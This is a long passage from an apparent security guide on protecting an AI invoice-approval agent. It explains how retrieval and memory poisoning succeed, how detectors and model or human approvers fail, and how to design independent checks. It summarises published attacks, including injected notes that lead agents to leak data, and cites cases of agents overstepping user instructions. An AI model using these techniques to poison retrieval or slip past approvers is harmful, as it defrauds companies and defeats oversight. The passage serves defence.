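Frauds that rely on visible falsehoods are not rare. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a campaign of more than a million emails in early August, which used fake executives, an invented email thread and false ServiceNow invoices to request payments of nearly $50,000. Visible text can mislead software too. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a made-up conversation that misled an AI summariser without any hidden text. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, by the business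 consultant Peta-Gaye Hardy (2026), gives a case close to Marlow's, in which the supplier and the invoice are real, the amount matches the contract, and only the account number has changed. The request to change it came from the managing director's own email address, and nobody phoned to check.

The intake checks compare the message with itself, with general format rules, or with a list of known senders. None of them compares the message with the account number that Marlow confirmed, so the company has to do that at the approval step.

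## Threats in the vector database and in retrieval

A forged letter that passes the intake checks ends up in the vector database, but the attack works only if the database returns the planted chunk for some invoice and the model then acts on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

### The retrieval condition

The database scores stored chunks against a query, which in the invoice workflow is the text of the new invoice. Most systems use cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

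sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

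Suppose the five best genuine chunks for Marlow Print's invoice score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71, and an attacker has planted a chunk that scores 0.75. If the database returns k chunks, a planted chunk with score p gets in only if

p > sₖ

where sₖ is the score of the k-th best genuine chunk. Here k is 5 and s₅ is 0.71, so the planted chunk takes fourth place and pushes out the chunk at 0.71. That loss can matter as much as the addition. If the lost chunk was the contract clause that caps Marlow's hourly rate, the model no longer sees the cap.

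If the planted chunk had scored 0.70, it would have had no effect on this invoice. If the company retrieved only three chunks, the score to beat would rise to 0.77 and the planted chunk would not be retrieved, but the model would also have less genuine evidence. Planting several chunks is harder, because getting m of them retrieved requires the lowest-scoring one to beat the genuine chunk ranked k − m + 1. Two planted chunks must each beat 0.74, and five must each beat 0.82.

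The condition doesn't depend on the size of the database. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) attacked 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and found no visible link between size and success. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the query. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.82 on average when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. In the invoice database, planted text is therefore retrieved most easily for the suppliers the company knows least about, such as a new supplier with nothing on file, and less easily for a supplier with a detailed contract and years of letters.

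### The generation condition

For a single invoice, and before any approval check, the chance that a planted chunk corrupts the agent's output is

P(corrupted output) = P(retrieved) × P(model acts on it, given that it was retrieved)

Zou and colleagues designed their attack around the two factors. They picked 100 questions from each of three collections, chose a wrong answer to each question, and planted five short texts per question. Each text contained a copy of the question, which made the database return the text, and a passage supporting the wrong answer. Using Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts), 99% from HotpotQA (5,233,329) and 91% from MS MARCO (8,841,823), although the attacker had no access to the model or the retriever.

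They also tried each part alone on Natural Questions. When they planted only the question, the database returned it every time, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they planted only the false passage, the database returned about half of the planted texts and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

These results are historical, since newer models have long replaced PaLM 2. The setup also favoured the attacker, who planted five texts in a system that retrieved five, so the model often saw no genuine evidence. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on a system that usually retrieved 50 documents. One planted text per question never succeeded, while five succeeded 66% of the time. A single text can still be harmful, though, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one per question and reported better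 results than earlier attacks.

The second factor also depends on the action requested in the planted text. In one test, Chang and colleagues added a malicious email to a real archive of company emails and had an agent answer questions from the archive. The database returned that email in nearly every run. GPT-4o followed a request in the email to send a phishing link to the user's contacts 98% of the time, but followed a request to run the attacker's program only 2% of the time. When several agents divided the work, they ran the program 80% of the time, perhaps because the agent that ran code never saw the email and treated the request as coming from a fellow agent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the contrast between the tasks is more informative than the rates.

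### Whether ordinary queries find planted text

Many studies of prompt injection place the malicious text directly in the model's input, so they don't test whether a database would retrieve it. Chang and colleagues tested this by planting an instruction unrelated to the topic of the queries, and the database never returned it in any of the 11 collections. They then added a short string of words that a program had selected to make the text more similar to one particular query. In most collections, the database then returned the planted text almost every time. Generating a string cost as little as $0.21.

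This attacker needs to know the query and have either access to the embedding model or a good guess at which one the company uses. Strings made for one model sometimes failed badly on another, with a success rate of 10% in one pairing. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that rerank results with a second model.

An attacker would find it hard to know the query in a system that answers employees' questions, but in the invoice workflow the query is the invoice, which the supplier writes. Someone posing as Marlow needs only an old Marlow invoice to predict the next one closely.

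The retrieval condition protects the company quite well against off-topic instructions but much less against relevant false information. The finding that plain text never gets retrieved concerns an off-topic instruction, whereas a forged letter about Marlow's bank details resembles a Marlow invoice. Zou and colleagues' false passages were also on topic, and the database returned between 36% and 99% of them, depending on the collection, even when they did not include a copy of the question.

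### Newer attacks and their assumptions

Planted text that copies the user's question is easy to filter out, because genuine documents rarely contain the user's exact words. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) didn't copy the question. They mixed the false claims with harmless material and changed some words so that the planted documents didn't sit close together in the embedding space. They tested the attack against seven defences. On HotpotQA, its average success rate was 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller commercial models. On the other two collections, which they tested only with open models, the averages were between 25% and 35%. The attacker still had to know each question and plant ten documents for it.

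One of the seven defences was reranking, which Chang and colleagues had left as an open question. With reranking, the attack still succeeded 56.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini. Reranking was even less effective against attacks that copy the question, because the copy makes the reranking model score the document as highly relevant too.

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the user's question in advance. The attacker plants a few passages on a topic they choose, then adds a phrase to whatever the user asks so that the system retrieves those passages. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on average. But the attacker must alter the query as well as the database, for example through a compromised browser plug-in, which is a strong assumption for an ordinary question-answering system. In the invoice workflow, however, any supplier can do both, because it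 sends the letters that the company stores and the invoices that serve as queries. A line added to an invoice could retrieve a letter that the supplier sent months earlier.

An attacker may not need access to a company's database if the agent reads the public web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Different searches on the same topic often led to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can edit. The researchers simulated a malicious comment by adding about 13 words to the search result for one such page, without changing the real page. Across 176 questions and three open systems, the search returned the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented product or business. For one system,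 Co-STORM, these rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, so 30.7% of all its runs produced a report that mentioned the invention.

These agents used GPT-4o-mini, another old model. It is also probably easier to get an agent to mention a made-up restaurant than to release a payment. Exposure to user-generated pages varied between products. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in reports from OpenAI's equivalent.

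| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can write | Whether a dishonest supplier could do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | The exact question | Five texts per question | Yes, if the company stores letters without reading them |
| Chang and colleagues | The query, and probably the embedding model | One text | Yes, if the company uses a common embedding model |
| Jung and colleagues | The exact question | Ten documents per question | Possibly, but ten letters on one subject might attract attention |
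| Wang and colleagues | Nothing about the user's question | A few passages and part of the query | Yes, with letters and an invoice |
| Zhang and colleagues | The topic, and which pages the agent tends to read | A comment on a public page | Only if the agent searches the web |

Most of these tests counted wrong answers to factual questions or mentions of an invented name. None involved an accounts department, so the rates can't be used to estimate the chance that a forged letter leads to a payment.

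### Notes and memories that outlast the attack

A planted chunk can appear in the top five results until someone removes it. The agent's own notes can prolong its effect, because a later search can retrieve a note based on a false letter even when it doesn't retrieve the letter itself.

*AgentPoison* (2024) was an early test of poisoning the data that agents retrieve. It placed malicious entries in the memories or knowledge bases of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare-records agent. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, and the agents' normal performance dropped by less than 1%. However, according to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker must know the internal workings of both the retriever and the model, and the entries are retrieved only when the query contains a particular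 trigger.

A later attack called MINJA needed no direct access to the memory. The attacker used the agent like any other user, and the agent stored the malicious records itself. Chu reports a 98.2% success rate at getting records stored. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the agent later did what the attacker wanted less often, at a rate of over 70% on most datasets, and criticises the evaluation for mostly using idealised settings. In the invoice workflow, the agent writes a note about every invoice, so the supplier is almost guaranteed to get something stored and only has to influence the note's content.

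Commercial assistants have had this problem too. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which a malicious website or document put instructions into ChatGPT's memory that made it send later conversations to an attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026) reported that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store a false memory about the user and use it after the original content was gone. Defences that relied on instructions to the model worked inconsistently.

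*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that aggressively writing to memory and retrieving from it helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The invoice agent writes to memory about as aggressively as possible, since it saves something about all 3,000 invoices each month.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that checking notes before saving them became a much less effective defence when an attack combined several entries or lay dormant until a particular context arose. For example, one note might record that Marlow has moved offices, a second that a sister company now handles its billing, and a third might give the sister company's account number. Each note could pass a check by itself, but together they support a payment to a stranger's account.

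In July, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argued that nobody had yet tested defences against memory poisoning through untrusted tool inputs on state-of-the-art agents. In November, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) introduced a benchmark with 155 multi-session tasks. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, but the effects differed considerably. A company therefore can't assume that a published attack rate for one memory design applies to its own.

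### Confidential and outdated chunks

Cosine similarity measures only how alike two texts are. It does not reflect whether the reader is allowed to see a chunk or whether the chunk is still valid, so retrieval can go wrong even when nobody has planted text.

If the invoice agent's login can read the whole database, its summary can show a clerk a confidential settlement with another supplier. Data can also leak between tenants, the separate customers of a shared service. In Schneider's example, a user at one company asks a legitimate question about revenue projections and receives text from another company's financial documents, because both companies' chunks are in the same store.

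Someone who can query the system can also use those queries to try to extract information from the vector database. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that make a model repeat retrieved passages and others that test whether a particular document is in the store. These attacks would be difficult for a supplier who never sees the agent's replies, but not for an employee with access to a chat window.

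Attackers can also steal the embeddings and reconstruct some of the original text. Schneider cites research that recovered 50% to 70% of the original words this way. Later work showed that attackers can do this without access to the original embedding model, by training a substitute. They first need to get the embeddings, perhaps through a breach, a dishonest insider or a badly configured interface. A backup of the vector database should therefore have the same protection as the contracts it came from. Encryption helps if someone steals the disk, but not if they use a valid login to export everything.

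Even when the database holds the new version of a policy, the old one can outrank it. Suppose finance staff lower the threshold for requiring a purchase order on an invoice from $2,000 to $1,000. For an invoice of $1,500, the old paragraph scores 0.79 and the new one, which uses different wording, scores 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.71, the model receives only the old rule and recommends payment without a purchase order. Checking who wrote the old paragraph won't help, because it comes from a trusted source. The company has to mark the old version as superseded and exclude it from the search.

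### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, combined several of these problems. Copilot could search both the victim's mailbox and internal files, so the attacker's email could end up in the model's input alongside confidential material. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that indirect injection is a real threat.

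The leak was possible because the system combined the email and the internal files in one input and also had a way to send data out. Permission checks wouldn't have prevented it, because the user was entitled to read both.

Slack's AI assistant had a similar but less serious flaw. Schneider reports that a message in a public channel could make the assistant show a user a phishing link that leaked data from their conversation. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. Slack acknowledged and fixed the flaw on the same day in August 2024, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

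### Separate stores and permission filters

The invoice company could put policies and signed contracts in one store, and supplier letters and the agent's notes in another. Its software might then retrieve the three best-scoring chunks from the first store and the two best-scoring chunks from the second. The planted chunk, which scored 0.75, would compete only with letters and notes, so it could no longer displace the contract clause, which scored 0.71.

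The poisoning studies above didn't test this arrangement, but its effect on retrieval follows from applying the condition p > sₖ to each store separately. It requires a second search per invoice, and the fixed shares will sometimes exclude a useful letter in favour of an irrelevant policy. Separation protects the genuine evidence, but the model can still read the planted letter.

Leaving out the less trusted store would remove both. Zhang and colleagues tried the equivalent by dropping user-generated pages, which blocked the attack but made the reports worse. An accounts department may lose less, since it needs only a few kinds of fact from suppliers' letters, such as new rates, and staff could check those and enter them in a table.

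A permission filter limits which chunks the database may consider. For Marlow's invoice, it could allow general policies, Marlow's contract, and letters and notes about Marlow. The filter has to run before the ranking. If it runs afterwards and removes two of the five best chunks because they concern other suppliers, the model receives only three. Filtering first lets the next two permitted chunks take their places.

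If the labels are correct, the filter removes all other suppliers' chunks from the results. That would stop a note about Marlow from influencing Dalby Cleaning's bill and a rival's invoice from retrieving Marlow's prices. The filter doesn't stop a forged letter in Marlow's name, because that letter carries Marlow's label.

Most of the effort goes into keeping the filter reliable. Schneider points out that many vector databases leave it to the application to add the right filter to every query, so a single query without one can leak data. A separate index for each tenant is harder to get wrong but more expensive and complicated to run. The filter should also use the clerk's permissions when the software prepares a summary for the clerk, because the agent's own login can read everything.

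### Poisoning detectors

Detectors examine the retrieved text and try to remove planted chunks before they reach the model. Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, uses three checks. The first groups the retrieved documents by similarity, using a second embedding model, and keeps the largest group. The second removes documents whose opening words repeat the query. The third uses a language model to check whether each document contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

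Munir and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows about the defence and rephrases the question instead of copying it. The table shows the results for Natural Questions. The undefended rate was lower against the adaptive attacker partly because that test used live retrieval.

| Attacker | No defence | First two checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the question | 67% | 3% | 9% |
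| Rephrases the question | 45% | 32% | 15% |

The third check made the result slightly worse against the simpler attacker because it also discarded genuine documents. Against the adaptive attacker, it raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per query, compared with about a third of a second for the system with only the first two checks. For 3,000 invoices a month, that is 13 to 16 hours of processing, which is tolerable for work that nobody is waiting for.

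The tests used 100 questions per collection and GPT-3.5-turbo, and didn't include attackers who know which models the detector uses. The invoice workflow retrieves five chunks, and when TRIS had only five documents to group, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The company would have to retrieve at least ten candidates, preferably 50, run the checks on those, and pass the best five to the model.

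Keeping the largest group could also backfire over time. If the agent repeats a false claim in enough notes, those notes may become the largest group, and the check would then remove the genuine letter that contradicts them.

Checks against the model's own knowledge have a more basic limitation, because no model will have learned Marlow's rates or bank details in training. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, the third check returned no verdict on any of them. Abstaining is better than guessing, but the company would be paying for a check that rarely applies.

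TrustRAG, an older detector that removes tight clusters of documents and documents that conflict with the model's knowledge, can also remove legitimate documents. It was the most effective of the seven defences against Jung and colleagues' attack, reducing the success rate to 23.9% with GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But when they tested it on questions about fictional events, with no attack taking place, it removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A company's private records are much closer to those fictional events than to encyclopedia facts.

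A simpler detector that looks only for copies of the question did little harm to normal answers. With GPT-5.4-mini, it limited the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack to 9.2%, but Jung and colleagues' attack still succeeded 75.5% of the time.

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) set their detector's threshold to quarantine no more than 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set. At that rate, the invoice company would lose about 75 of the 15,000 genuine chunks it retrieves each month. The detector kept planted pages from reaching the model when the attacks were of types its developers had already worked with. In a follow-up with 104 cases, however, no attack clearly succeeded even without it, so the test couldn't show whether the detector reduces successful attacks.

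A detector is worth adding as a check, particularly one that looks for copied queries. The results don't justify using it instead of separate stores and filters, which work without having to recognise an attacker's style.

### Provenance and deletion by source

Provenance is a record of where a chunk came from. For a supplier letter, it should include the sender, the date, the channel, the result of the sender check, and a link to the original file. For one of the agent's notes, it should also list the invoice and the five chunks the model read. At 36,000 notes a year, the 180,000 added chunk references take up very little space. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, has to write these records.

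Provenance is most useful after someone discovers the fraud, when the company has to find everything the letter influenced. Like a sender check, it doesn't show whether a chunk is true.

Suppose that the database returned a forged letter for four invoices, and that each of the four resulting notes came up for four later invoices. The database now contains the letter and 20 notes that it may have influenced. Deleting only the letter removes one of the 21 entries. To delete by source, the company would:

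1. Stop the database from returning the letter or any of the affected notes.
2. Delete every chunk made from the letter, along with its embedding.
3. Follow the provenance records to the notes based on those chunks, then to notes based on those notes, and delete them too.
4. Remove the same entries from copies of the database, including any backup that someone might restore.
5. Run the original invoices as queries again and check that nothing from the letter comes back.

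Deleting a file doesn't necessarily delete the data the system derived from it. Tran and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that was supposed to have been deleted.

Deleting notes by source will remove some harmless ones, since the letter may not have affected many of the decisions. The company can rebuild those notes from its payment records, which don't depend on the agent's wording. Without provenance, the only safe option would be to delete every note written since the letter arrived, which could be 18,000 notes after six months. Staff can also use the list of affected notes to find the 20 payments they need to check by hand.

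## Threats at the approval step

Marlow Print's invoice with the altered account number passed every intake check, so the approval step is the company's last chance to stop the $4,200 payment. The current rule for small invoices would approve it.

### What each approver can check

An approver can be a fixed rule, a second model or a person. For each one, the threat model should record what evidence it uses, who could have written that evidence, and what the approver could check elsewhere. The invoice workflow has no second model yet, so the second-model row shows the simplest way to add one.

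| Approver | Evidence it uses | Who could have written it | What it could check independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The amount and recommendation in the agent's record | The supplier, through the agent | The purchase order, delivery record and confirmed bank account |
| Second model | The invoice, the agent's summary and the same five chunks | The supplier, and anyone whose text the database returned | The same company records, if software supplies them |
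| Person | The agent's summary | The supplier, through the agent | The original document, the company records, and the supplier by phone |

A rule gives the same answer every time, and no wording in an invoice can override it, but it tests only what its developers thought of. A model can recognise that "printer servicing" and "maintenance of office equipment" are probably the same job. A person can do this too, and can also ask the office manager whether anyone came to service the printers. None of these strengths helps much in the current workflow, because everything in the third column ultimately comes from the supplier.

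### Common-cause failure

When several approvers rely on the same text, one forgery can mislead them all. If the agent accepts a forged letter as proof that Marlow has changed banks, a reviewer who reads that letter, or a summary of it, will probably accept it too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, as when two emergency pumps share a power supply that fails.

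For an attacked invoice that needs a reviewer's approval,

P(wrong payment) = P(agent errs) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the agent erred)

Suppose attackers send 1,000 invoices and the agent errs on 10% of them, so it wrongly recommends paying 100. An independent reviewer who misses 10% of those errors lets 10 payments through, or 1% of the attacks. A reviewer who relies on the same corrupted text might miss 80% of the errors and let 80 payments through, or 8% of the attacks. Multiplying separately measured error rates for the agent and the reviewer can therefore make a workflow look safer than it is, by a factor of eight in this invented example.

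Most of that 80% has little to do with how careful the reviewer is. Say the corrupted text settles the matter for a share s of the agent's errors, and the reviewer misses a share m of the rest:

miss rate = s + (1 − s)m

With m at 10%, the miss rate reaches 80% when s is about 78%. A more diligent reviewer who halves m to 5% still misses 79%. If the company instead gives the reviewer better evidence and s falls to 20%, the miss rate drops to 28%, and 2.8% of attacks succeed.

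Adding a second reviewer of the same text has a similarly small effect. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, the 80 wrong payments would fall to 64, but a sentence that fools one reviewer will often fool the other. A single check against outside evidence that misses 10% would cut the 80 to 8. The current rule for small invoices would stop none of the 100, because it accepts the recommendation, which is already wrong.

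### Models as reviewers

Buying the second model from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

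Those models are old now, and approving an invoice is different from answering a multiple-choice question. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a newer paper on grading, reports a similar result. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of model built for such judgements.

Using different reviewers still helps catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through 11 AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all 11 together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, multiplying their miss rates implies that practically none would have escaped all 11, but seven did. This fits the warning in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) that extra judges help less than their number suggests. Litvak didn't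 measure false alarms.

All seven of those errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness in clinical notes. They had model judges score pairs of notes, one complete and one flawed. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered text, and in 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

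Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't detect omissions well enough to be useful. Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped somewhat. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. An accounts department has an advantage because it can write the list once. Every payment needs a purchase order, a delivery record and a confirmed account, and ordinary code can check that all three exist.

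A second model also has to use the evidence available to it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one model check nine financial figures in a draft brief against company filings, which it could look up one line at a time. In the key comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given this rate, it caught every error. When it was told that only 3% were wrong, 29 of 40 reviews looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped, and 26 of 40 reviews called the track record unverified but checked nothing.

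The experiment was small, with one reviewer model and planted errors. It still suggests that software should perform the lookup every time and give the model the result, because a reviewer told that the invoice agent is nearly always right may skip the lookup.

What to leave out of the reviewer's input also matters, because text under review can manipulate a model that judges it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approver that receives the user's requests and a coding agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the output of tools, where an attacker's text would arrive. On real traffic, the approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions, which Anthropic counted as false alarms, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver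 identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

The invoice company could copy this arrangement by giving a second model the proposed payment and the company's own records, without the supplier's letters or the agent's summary. But Anthropic notes that its approver can't verify whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. The same limitation applies to account numbers, so code has to compare the account number in the payment with the confirmed one.

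### People as reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to accept wrong advice or overlook problems the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

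The task most like a clerk's is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), where 2,784 people checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against the tables they came from. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, and 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Comparing Marlow's invoice and confirmed account number side by side is like the easier checks, while deciding whether a contract allows a charge is closer to the hardest.

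People also rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value, so the clerk's screen should make holding an item as quick as approving it. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

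A clerk who is accountable for the company's money may well be less prone to automation bias than a paid study participant. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, and that the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of US military cadets.

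A high volume of approval requests can also overload reviewers, which OWASP lists as a separate threat. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model-based approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

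Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The overlap between the model's errors and the testers' is still informative. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the model let through, about 5%. If the errors had been independent, they would have been expected to catch nearly 14%. The commands that the model missed may have been harder for people to recognise for the same reasons.

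*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on haste and automation bias as inconclusive, so time pressure may not explain such results. Uninformative approval requests are another likely cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 cases because the request showed a command but not what it would do.

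In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval request should show. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what the file contains. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

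| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

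Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether rearranging it helped, because the statistical interval included the possibility of no effect. Even with the best screen, nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and a clerk who sees one fraudulent invoice in a thousand will expect fraud less than the test's participants did.

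### Splitting, gaps and switched payments

Rules avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but they can have gaps. A supplier can get $12,000 without a clerk's review by sending three $4,000 invoices, each within the $5,000 limit. The company could apply the limit to each supplier's total over 30 days, but this would delay honest suppliers who do many small jobs, and a fraudster could space the invoices further apart. Subtracting every payment from the balance of a purchase order works better, because the payments can't add up to more than the company ordered. A running total for each bank account helps catch one person billing under several names.

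Missing data causes failures that are harder to notice. Suppose the rule holds an invoice if its account number differs from the one on file. A new supplier has no number on file, so a carelessly written rule detects no difference and approves payment. Similarly, if the parser fails to read an amount, the rule might treat it as not exceeding $5,000. Each check therefore needs three possible results (pass, fail and unknown), and automatic payment should require a pass on every check. If a clerk doesn't answer an approval request, the result should also be unknown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause when nobody answers.

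Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that works this way and blocks both violations and unknowns. In 120 attacked runs of one agent, the number in which it carried out unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor received only part of the record, legitimate completion dropped to 76.7%. A company with incomplete purchase orders would similarly have many legitimate invoices held up until someone found the paperwork.

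The company can also make a different payment from the one it approved. Suppose the clerk approves $6,000 to Marlow's usual account, but the agent then prepares the payment instruction again and takes the account number from a forged letter. The clerk's decision was correct, but it didn't cover the payment that went out. The same problem occurs if someone edits the record between approval and payment, or if the software uses one approval twice.

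*The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a safeguard for a customer support agent that sends emails. The software uses a single hash to tie the approval to the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact contents of the action, including the recipients. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. The component that sends the email checks all of these details again before sending it. For an invoice, the hash should cover the supplier, amount, currency, account number, invoice number and purchase order. Each approval should also work only once and expire after a day or so, since a purchase order can be cancelled after approval.

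### A safer approval path

These remedies fit together in a fixed order:

1. **The agent proposes a payment.** It can create a proposal but has no login for the payment system, so an attacker who controls the agent gets only a false proposal.
2. **Code matches the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record.** The order shows what the company agreed to buy, and the delivery record shows what it received. Different employees should write the two, so that neither can invent a purchase alone. For Marlow's work, the office manager can sign for the hours spent on the printers.
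3. **Code compares the bank details with the company's supplier record.** The agent can't edit this record. An employee changes it only after phoning the supplier on a number already on file, because a forged letter may include the forger's phone number.
4. **An approver decides.** If all the checks pass on a small invoice, the rule approves it. Otherwise the clerk sees the original document, the company's records and the exact payment side by side, with any mismatch marked.
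5. **The approval service issues an approval for that exact payment.** The agent can't create one, and a line in its record saying that the clerk agreed has no effect.
6. **The payment system checks the approval and pays.** It can't approve anything itself, and it refuses a payment that differs in any field.

The clerk should also record their own view of the payment before seeing the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. This step takes longer, so the company might reserve it for the largest payments.

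Separate logins limit what one compromised component can do, but it is the matching steps that make the evidence independent. If the approval service and the payment system both took the account number from the agent's summary, a wrong number in the summary would be wrong in both systems, even with separate logins.

On this path, Marlow's altered invoice passes the match in step 2, because Marlow did the work and charged the agreed amount. It fails step 3, and the clerk phones Marlow and learns that the account hasn't changed. An injected instruction to recommend payment achieves little, because the recommendation no longer releases money. The design is weaker against an employee who signs for work that never happened, or two employees who collude. It also depends on staff making the phone call even when a familiar colleague emails to say there's no time.

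### What checking costs and what to automate

Matching takes work from people outside the accounts department. If recording each delivery takes a minute, 3,000 invoices a month require 50 hours of work, spread across everyone who receives goods. If 5% of invoices then fail to match and each takes ten minutes to sort out, that adds 25 hours. If 20 suppliers a month change banks, phoning them for 15 minutes each adds another five hours.

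Manual review potentially takes the most staff time. At five minutes per invoice, a clerk would need 250 hours a month to examine all 3,000, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs. If 300 of them exceed $5,000, reviewing only those takes 25 hours. Delay matters less, since suppliers usually allow weeks for payment. Holding an invoice for a day or two might forfeit an early-payment discount, but that is a poor reason to skip a check, because October's fraudsters used an expiring discount to hurry their victims.

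Lijo's break-even calculation can be adapted to show where manual review is worthwhile. If a check costs C, the reviewer catches a share d of bad invoices and a bad invoice loses L, reviewing pays when the share of bad invoices exceeds

q* = C / (d × L)

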